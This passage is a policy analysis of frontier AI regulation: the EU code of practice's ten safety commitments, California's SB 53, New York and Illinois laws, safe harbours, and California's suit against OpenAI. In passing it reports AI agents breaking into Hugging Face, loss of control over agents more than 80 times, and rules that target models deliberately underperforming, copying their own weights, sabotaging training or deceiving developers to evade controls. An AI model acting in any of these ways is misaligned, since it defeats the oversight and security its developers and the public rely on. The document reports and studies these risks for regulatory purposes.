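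Waiting to request a standard has advantages, because a standard written in 2025 could have locked in testing methods that are now out of date. But it also prevents the Commission from writing technical rules itself. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission issue such rules, called common specifications, and a provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a standard. As adopted in 2024, the article allows this only if the Commission has first requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate.

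### What following the code is worth

Article 56 of the EU AI Act provides for codes of practice as a stopgap. Independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose AI over nine months, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission found the code adequate in an opinion of 1 August. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk can rely on the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, or use "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses.

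| Route | Legal effect | Open to frontier developers in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | No |
| Common specification | The same presumption | No |
| Code of practice | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption | Yes |
| Alternative adequate means | Depends on the Commission's assessment | Yes |

The difference affects who bears the burden of proof. If Alder, the more cautious of the two imaginary developers, could follow a harmonised standard, a regulator who thought its model unsafe would have to show why the standard wasn't enough. If Alder follows the code, it has good evidence of compliance, but the regulator can still ask whether it has met the underlying duty. Under the code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats, said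 signatories would have a presumption of compliance, but recital 41 of the 2026 amendments states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

The same amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. Under Recital 117 of the original EU AI Act, such approval could have given a code general validity across the EU. Signing still has practical benefits. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

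### The ten commitments

The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting wrote they had assumed the safety chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold.

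The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. It seldom names its sources, so the table relies mostly on resemblance to identify them.

| Commitment | Nearest existing sources |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and security framework | Developers' frontier safety frameworks |
| 2. Risk identification | General risk-management standards |
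| 3. Risk analysis | General risk-management standards, developers' model evaluations |
| 4. Risk acceptance | ISO's risk criteria, developers' capability thresholds, engineers' safety margins |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Developers' frameworks |
| 6. Security mitigations | Information-security standards, RAND's report on model weights |
| 7. Model reports | Safety cases, developers' reports on new models |
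| 8. Responsibilities | Corporate governance in banks and safety-critical industries |
| 9. Incident reporting | Product-safety and cybersecurity rules |
| 10. Documentation | Management-system standards, EU product law |

Commitment 1 turns a developer's voluntary framework into a document with required contents. The developer must send it without redactions to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and reassess it at least once a year. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has already built. This new forecast gives the regulator some time to prepare.

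**Commitment 2** combines ISO's open-ended search for risks with the fixed lists that developers use. Providers must look for risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Whatever they find, they must also assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Difficulty of measurement is not a valid reason to leave one of these out, as it might have been under OpenAI's conditions.

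Commitment 3 requires an estimate of both the probability and the severity of harm, a step that most developers' frameworks leave implicit. The estimate doesn't have to be numerical, so "unlikely" and "high impact" can be enough. The rules on testing are stricter. Providers must try to bring out a model's full abilities and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms, and they should normally give testers at least 20 business days.

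Under **Commitment 4**, a provider decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It explains why these tiers keep the risk acceptable and adds a safety margin to allow for uncertain test results and safeguards that may fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

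These rules would have made it harder for Birch, the other imaginary developer, to release its model after an inconclusive trial. Birch would have to allow for the trial's uncertainty in its safety margin. It had also argued that a competitor's model was just as dangerous. The code reduces some duties for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", but Birch would need detailed knowledge of the reference model, including access to its weights, which it does not have for its competitor's model. However, the code sets no maximum number of deaths and no minimum safety margin, so Birch could still propose its high threshold and try to justify it.

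**Commitment 5** requires safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks. The eight kinds it lists, such as filters and gradual release, are only examples.

**Commitment 6** requires the provider to specify which attackers its security should stop. These must include outsiders roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. This is almost the same as RAND's SL3, which gives the budget in dollars and is two levels below SL5. The code follows the borrowed standards in listing measures such as encryption and regular access reviews. Its larger addition is to count AI models among possible insider threats, so the provider must guard against a model that copies its own weights or sabotages training.

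Commitment 7 comes closest to a safety case. Before release, the provider writes a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions this explanation would no longer hold. It also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. This is an improvement on summaries, although the provider draws the samples. The report isn't an application for permission to release the model. If the AI Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full version up to 15 business days late, by which time the model could have been on sale for three weeks.

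Commitment 8 separates the people who take risks from those who check them. It recommends that, in larger companies, the executive who monitors risk not also run research or product development, which would help to prevent the conflict over authority that Mylius described. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, whereas most of the frameworks in the Oxford comparison promised no resources. A provider that follows the recommended arrangement is presumed to have met this part of the code, much as following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance on a larger scale.

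Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A provider has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI's five-day deadline for reporting the break-in at Hugging Face would have been 25 July 2026. The code sets no deadline for telling the victim.

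Commitment 10 requires providers to keep documentation for at least ten years after release. They have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the regulator may see far more than the public does.

Others now also borrow from the code. METR (2025) published a template for a company's safety framework that draws mainly on the code and less on existing company policies.

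### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European firms with no model near the frontier, so the safety chapter probably doesn't apply to them. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, aren't on the list either.

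Companies that didn't sign the code can still be judged against it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the frameworks of eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with the code's rules on decisions and responsibilities.

### A provider with borrowed standards alone

Suppose Birch sells its model in Europe but doesn't sign the code. It offers the Commission the evidence it has from borrowed standards and methods: certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001, a report from assessors who checked its research cluster against SP 800-53, and a safety case. Article 55 gives Birch four main duties.

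| Duty | What Birch can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks | Test procedures, records and the evidence in its safety case | A finished standard for testing frontier models |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Its risk assessments and the argument in its safety case | An agreed limit on risk to the public |
| Track and report serious incidents | A response plan and staff who know whom to call | A duty in the standards to tell the AI Office, and a deadline |
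| Protect the model and its infrastructure | Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and the assessors' report | An agreed attacker, and proof that the controls would stop it |

Birch's evidence is strongest on security, because the assessors have compared real settings with detailed controls. Birch could meet the duty on incidents fairly easily by adding the AI Office's address and the code's deadlines to its response plan.

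Testing is harder because the Act calls for evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools", but ISO's standard for testing generative AI is still a draft. Birch could follow guidance from the international network of AI safety institutes, but it would have to explain why those methods are good enough for its model.

The largest gap concerns systemic risk. The Act requires Birch to reduce the danger to the public, but Birch's auditors confirmed only that it followed its own criteria. The safety case might show whether Birch reduced that danger if the company used evidence about its own model instead of a comparison with a competitor, and repeated the trial with more volunteers.

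The Act doesn't define what makes alternative means "adequate". Birch would be safest showing an equivalent for each measure in the code. That would take as much work as following the code, and UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has announced stricter controls for companies that don't sign. A signatory can also use the same certificates, since the code accepts that providers may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions. Borrowed standards are therefore more useful as evidence of compliance with the code than as a replacement for it.

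### The regulator's powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if these aren't enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office handles these tasks, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

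Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

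None of the voluntary standards comes with comparable powers. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors who are refused access can withhold a certificate, but they can't take a model off the market.

### Outside evaluators

Before release, the code also requires a provider to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. These evaluators must not depend financially on the provider, and the provider must not control their conclusions. It must also give them enough access, information and time. After release, the provider must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

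The provider must not retaliate against these later evaluators if they follow certain rules, and normally it can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. In some early AI audits, developers could block publication. But the provider chooses the evaluators, no accreditation body vouches for them, and the code doesn't specify what share of an evaluator's income from one customer counts as financial dependence.

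The code also allows two exceptions to outside testing before release. A provider needs no outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to a reference model. It can also proceed without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then count their absence as extra uncertainty. Few organisations can test frontier models, so the second exception could matter in practice.

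### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably more reliable because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

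One set of questions covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

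Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary tool that comes before formal proceedings. They show that the AI Office is asking about the right subjects, including external evaluations, but they don't yet show whether it can judge the answers. It has help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it evidence that companies would not volunteer.

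Staffing may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. In July 2025, the chairs who led the code's drafting called for 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, because Britain's AI Security Institute was recruiting experts the office needed. In the 2026 amendments, legislators were still urging the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical staff.

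### Is the code precise enough to audit?

Critics can point to how often the code uses the word "appropriate". It requires safeguards, safety margins and the number of risk scenarios to be appropriate, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Auditors could easily disagree about what meets that definition.

Critics can also point to the drafting history. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still contained key performance indicators, which would have given auditors definite measures to check. The drafters dropped them from the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and announced that the final version would have none. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

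But CSET adds that a provider has to fix its criteria in advance. Birch couldn't quietly raise its threshold after a worrying test result. It could amend its framework, but would have to log the change, give its reasons and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A more favourable commentary, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), argues that the code turns the Act's broad duties into concrete standards that will probably make companies' practices safer.

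Both sides are partly right, because the code is more precise in some places than in others. An auditor can use records to check whether a company reported a breach within five days, supplied five random samples or kept its head of research from also monitoring risk, but not whether a safety margin is large enough. Performance indicators might not have shown that either, since a company can meet a target for the number of tests without learning whether its model is safe.

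Vague terms also cause fewer problems when a regulator interprets them than when an auditor hired by each company does. The AI Office can apply one reading to every provider and change it as testing improves, whereas revising a harmonised standard would take much longer. It chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the code consistently. The drafters told readers to interpret the text in light of its purpose, so a company that follows the wording but ignores an obvious danger has a weak defence.

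This argument depends on the regulator publishing its interpretations. The European Commission published its first detailed interpretation, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, in October 2026. It covers Commitment 8, analysing the legal text and drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist that an auditor could use to review a company's organisation chart. A similar document on Commitment 4 would be more valuable but much harder to write, because it would have to explain how large a safety margin should be when a small trial suggests that a model might help someone make a pathogen.

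## California, New York and Illinois: laws that point to outside standards

American states have asked less of developers than the EU has. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their own rules on a list of subjects, including how they use standards written by others, and then holds each developer to the rules it published. It has no counterpart to the ten commitments in the EU's code.

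Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and have gross annual revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A start-up with a very capable model but little revenue doesn't have to publish a framework.

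A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework". According to the official digest on the website of the Californian news organisation CalMatters, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It must also cover capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incidents, and the risks of using models inside the company.

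The word "approaches" means that the developer has to describe how it approaches standards, but the law names no standard that it must adopt, and no agency has to approve the description. This is close to a duty to consider standards, which is the weakest way a law can take them up. A developer could probably comply by writing that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 for governance and has found no suitable standard for testing a model's knowledge of biology, but it would violate the law if it left the subject out altogether.

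SB 53 is more specific about how much harm counts. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

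Under that definition, the Californian framework of Birch, the less cautious of the two imaginary developers, would have to treat an attack that kills 400 people as catastrophic, although Birch had drawn its own line at thousands of deaths. But the law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material, and it doesn't stop Birch from releasing the model. With each new frontier model, Birch has to publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and describes what part outside evaluators played.

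Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, 2025) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and any harm large enough to be catastrophic. The only other incidents are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and no reported damage came near $1 billion, so the clause on deception is probably the only one that could have applied. The EU's code has a separate category for serious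 cybersecurity breaches.

The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

### Which standards a framework can name

The law sends developers to look for standards, and for most of the subjects that matter they won't find a finished one.

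| Subject | Outside texts a developer could name | What it would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | ISO/IEC 23894, on how to set criteria | Where each threshold lies |
| Testing | Guidance from the network of AI safety institutes | Which tests to run, and on how many people |
| Security of weights | ISO/IEC 27001, NIST SP 800-53, RAND's security levels | Which attackers to plan for |
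| Incidents | The October 2026 guide from NIST and two other agencies | When staff must stop an activity |
| Governance | ISO/IEC 42001 | How much risk managers may accept |

The ISO texts are international standards, and NIST's publications are the closest thing the United States has to national standards in this field. RAND's levels are neither, but they might count as best practice if enough companies adopted them.

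"Industry-consensus best practices" is the loosest of the three terms. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on safety frameworks. If its members agree on a practice, they can reasonably call it an industry consensus, and the law then recognises a rule that the companies wrote for themselves. The companies may well know the most about such a new field, but their agreement lacks the authority of the consensus behind an ISO standard because nobody outside the industry had a vote.

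Because a developer must comply with its framework, the wording matters. Suppose Alder, the more cautious developer, writes that it applies the high baseline of SP 800-53 to its research cluster, and lists four exceptions. Birch writes that its security "draws on leading international standards, including ISO/IEC 27001". Both have described an approach, but an investigator could compare Alder's settings with the baseline, find a fifth exception and seek a penalty, while hardly anything Birch does could contradict its statement.

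SB 53 can make a voluntary standard binding, but only when a developer names it precisely, which the developer's lawyers will advise against. A strict attorney general could object that Birch has not described *how* it incorporates anything. It is uncertain whether a court would agree.

A company can also separate its legal promises from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. This is a sensible way to keep ambitious plans from becoming liabilities. However, readers have to check which document contains a promise to know whether California can enforce it.

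### A dispute over one sentence

The first public dispute about compliance came within six weeks. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The coding model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework.

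The dispute was over when the framework requires safeguards against a model that works against its developer. The Midas Project thought the "high" rating was enough to trigger them. OpenAI thought they were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this model could not do. Fortune reported that OpenAI considered itself in compliance and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the claim is only an allegation.

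An outside standard usually has a body that can explain unclear clauses. ISO committees answer questions about their standards, and the EU's AI Office can publish its reading of the code. Here, the company that wrote the sentence also explained it, after the model was ready. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks.

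Companies can also change their frameworks. SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework every year and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A developer could therefore raise a threshold in March and publish its reasons in April. The public would at least know about the change, which was not true before 2026.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised that version for requiring companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced most of these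 requirements with California's approach, in which a company publishes a framework and follows it.

New York kept some stricter provisions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened. The maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and report each year.

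Removing the word "unreasonable" gives courts less reason to consult borrowed standards. To decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a court would have to ask what a careful developer does, and a standard from ISO or NIST would be obvious evidence. A court mostly doesn't need such a standard to decide whether a company followed its own framework.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, also requires a published framework, reports on new models and summaries of risk assessments. It goes further than the California and New York laws in checking developers, who will need an independent audit every year from 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

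*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on the Illinois bill, reports that the law has rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing results. It describes the auditor's task as verifying that a company's safety protocols comply with state law. The law's central duty is to implement a framework the company wrote, so the auditor's criteria will presumably come largely from the company.

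Even so, this would fix one weakness in the audit of Birch. Birch could keep its published framework out of its ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but it would no longer have that choice in Illinois. The auditor would still have no basis for objecting to a promise that was too weak. A bank's auditors have less of this problem because the bank can't write its own accounting rules.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. The Californian legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test voluntarily for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent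 this. They could both be right. A company can meet a weak legal requirement with a superficial assessment, but nobody has finished writing the criteria that a strong requirement needs.

### California's rules for the people who check

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI developers against set criteria. According to the Transparency Coalition, it calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups of interested parties to set standards and procedures for these organisations. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits.

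Each law depends on the other. Without standards, a customer would learn from the registry only that an auditor exists and has filled in a form. Companies would be free to hire an auditor who ignores the standards if there were no registry. Together, the laws could grow into something like accreditation, but only if the agency checks auditors' competence before registering them, or removes those whose work is poor.

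The two laws don't make frontier developers buy an audit. California will therefore have rules for auditors before it requires audits. Illinois does require them and will need auditors by 2028. If the Californian working groups produce something usable next year, an Illinois auditor could borrow it. Virginia may become another source. Its HB 797 directed a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing such auditors, and the state's legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027.

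SB 813 was more ambitious when it was introduced in 2025. That version would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage if a state-approved body had certified their model. Supporters hoped this would encourage companies to accept tough checks voluntarily. Critics worried that a company could choose the most lenient certifier and then be hard to sue.

Newsom also appointed a group of experts and asked it to report in November 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the group was to recommend whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit, and whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

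An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, would see things that a yearly visitor misses. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI with access to its research systems would have had 69 days to notice the agents' message board, and could have asked in June why an alert about it didn't stop the test.

But an embedded evaluator still needs criteria. Without them, a disagreement about that alert would set one person's judgement against that of the staff, who know the system better and have a deadline. The evaluator would also need somebody to report to outside the company. Evaluators already feel some pressure to please the companies that hire them, and working alongside the staff every day is unlikely to reduce it.

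More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. They want companies to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have, and to leave evaluators full control of what they publish. An expert group could agree on these rules about independence and access fairly quickly. It would be much harder to agree on how much evidence is enough to call a model safe, which the letter's proposals would not settle.

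### Safe harbours

Some states offer companies a safe harbour, usually a defence in court, for following a recognised text. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the most natural choice for American AI laws to cite. State legislators use it as a baseline, and the Transparency Coalition calls it the only generally recognised framework of its kind, though that overlooks ISO/IEC 23894.

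The NIST framework sorts an organisation's work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture. "Map" covers describing the setting in which people will use a system and identifying what could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about the results. NIST divides the functions into 72 outcomes. One is that the organisation has determined and documented its risk tolerance. Another is that people who did not build the system help assess it.

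In July 2024 NIST added a generative AI profile to the framework, with twelve risks and more than 200 suggested actions. The first risk is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the profile is at least relevant to frontier models. However, NIST emphasises that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, so Birch could satisfy it on this point by documenting a tolerance of several thousand deaths.

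| State law | Texts it recognises | What a company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 (data breaches) | Several security frameworks, including SP 800-53 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family | A defence against certain lawsuits after a breach |
| Colorado, 2024 (high-risk AI) | NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | A defence, if it also found and corrected the violation itself |
| Texas, 2025 (prohibited uses of AI) | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | Protection, if its own review process found the violation |
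| Montana, 2025 (AI that controls critical infrastructure) | NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | No protection, only a duty to consider the text |

Colorado's governor signed the act containing the defence but asked for changes to it at the same time, and legislators later postponed the act from February to June 2026. Texas's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Ohio companies have been able to use their state's defence since 2018.

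None of these laws is about catastrophic risks from frontier models. Colorado's concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and Texas's mostly prohibits AI built to cause harm, such as by encouraging self-harm. Neither would be of much use to a developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen.

Ohio's law shows how a safe harbour can work when the standards are detailed. A company that claims to follow SP 800-53 has to point to specific controls, and an opposing lawyer can hire an expert to check them. When a framework is revised, the company has a year to catch up, so the law stays current without another vote. A claim to follow NIST's AI framework is much harder to test. NIST doesn't certify anyone, and a judge deciding whether Birch "substantially complies" with the profile would have more than 200 suggestions to consider and no indication of how many are enough.

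A safe harbour is the stronger legal device because it gives a company a reason to follow a standard and keep evidence that it did. For the same reason, it does more harm if the standard is weak. SB 53 gives developers no legal protection for citing ISO/IEC 42001. If it did, people harmed by a certified company's model could lose their claim because the company had kept the required records. No state has yet offered frontier developers a safe harbour, which is probably for the best given what the available standards leave out.

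SB 53 contains one small provision that points to an outside standard. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer may then follow the federal rule instead.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Both are far older than SB 53 and apply to any business.

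The unfair competition law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The word "unlawful" lets the state bring in violations of other statutes, which could include SB 53. But the complaint opens with the claims that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and that its testing endangered everyone whose computers are connected to the internet, neither of which needs SB 53.

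The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. The state also considers OpenAI's assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments misleading. "Internal policies" is a broader term than the published framework that SB 53 makes binding, so a company can break an internal policy without breaking its framework.

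Some of the alleged facts are not really in dispute, since OpenAI has published its own account of the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure it had not made public. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than outside researchers had found.

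A court must decide whether any of this was unfair, fraudulent or a nuisance, and no court had tested the allegations when the state filed them. The complaint presents its facts as "based on information and belief". OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also mentioned the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

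Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reports. Such an order could matter more than SB 53's penalties because it could require OpenAI to take specific steps in its research systems, while a fine under SB 53 would only punish the company for breaking its promises.

To write the order, though, a judge would need to know what counts as adequate safeguards. Bonta compared AI with cars and toys at a press conference, and NPR reported that he summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". A toy with small parts can be checked with a test cylinder, but the nearest equivalents for an AI agent in a cybersecurity test are the controls in SP 800-53 and the guidance that agencies issued after the incident. The state could argue that using a separate credential for each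 research workload was ordinary good practice long before July. OpenAI could reply that no standard covered what its agents did. Borrowed standards may therefore have more influence as evidence in this case than they have had through SB 53.

The suit also shows how little information the state can get from a developer. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September. He complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI responds that it has engaged constructively. Either way, California has no counterpart to the EU's power to appoint experts and require access to a model. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that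 Bonta's office plans to employ an AI expert and "investigative technologists", who would be more useful with such access.

### Who chooses the yardstick

There is a reasonable case for SB 53 not naming a specific standard. Had legislators named one in 2025, they would probably have chosen ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI framework, neither of which limits how dangerous a model may be. Companies could then have offered a certificate or a checklist instead of an explanation. The open wording also covers standards that don't exist yet. If ISO finishes its standard for testing generative AI in 2027, developers will have to consider it the next time they review their frameworks, without any amendment to the law.

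Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 is hard to update and gives the state no way to set standards. An agency must report every year on whether the law needs updating, but legislators have to make any changes. The criticism is fair for the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which will go out of date, but less fair for the clause on standards, which will stay current longer than almost any other part of the law.

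The group's other complaint is more serious. It wants agencies to be able to start a formal process that draws on companies' existing commitments to set a minimum standard, and to hold every company to it. Under SB 53, however, Alder and Birch can read the same ISO documents, take different things from them and both comply. The state can punish a company for breaking its commitments but can't require it to strengthen them.

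A state could keep the open wording about which standards apply but let an agency, rather than the developer, judge whether a framework deals adequately with the standards available that year. A more modest change would require developers to list the relevant standards they rejected and give their reasons. Birch would then have to explain publicly why it ignored guidance that Alder follows, and an Illinois auditor could compare the company's framework with something outside it.

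In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The code is much more detailed than SB 53, so this would have raised the standard in some respects and spared companies duplicate paperwork. But a company that signed the code would have counted as compliant in California even if it then neglected the code. It would have answered to the AI Office in Brussels, which receives the unredacted reports, while California's attorney general would have had neither the reports nor a duty under California law to enforce against the company.

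## Australia and China: importing standards written abroad

Australia has no leading AI developer, so it has to regulate models that foreign companies build and test abroad. Even California's attorney general has had trouble getting information from OpenAI, which has its headquarters in the state. Australia has often used standards written elsewhere. Soon after ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, Standards Australia, the national standards body, issued the same text as an Australian standard.

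### From voluntary guidance to a promise of law

In September 2024 the Australian government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", which drew openly on ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework. The government also proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses, but Region (2026) reports that it dropped them in 2025. More voluntary guidance followed that year. In *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the December 2025 National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised targeted laws where needed. These texts could help a bank or a hospital use AI responsibly, but they did little to govern companies building frontier models.

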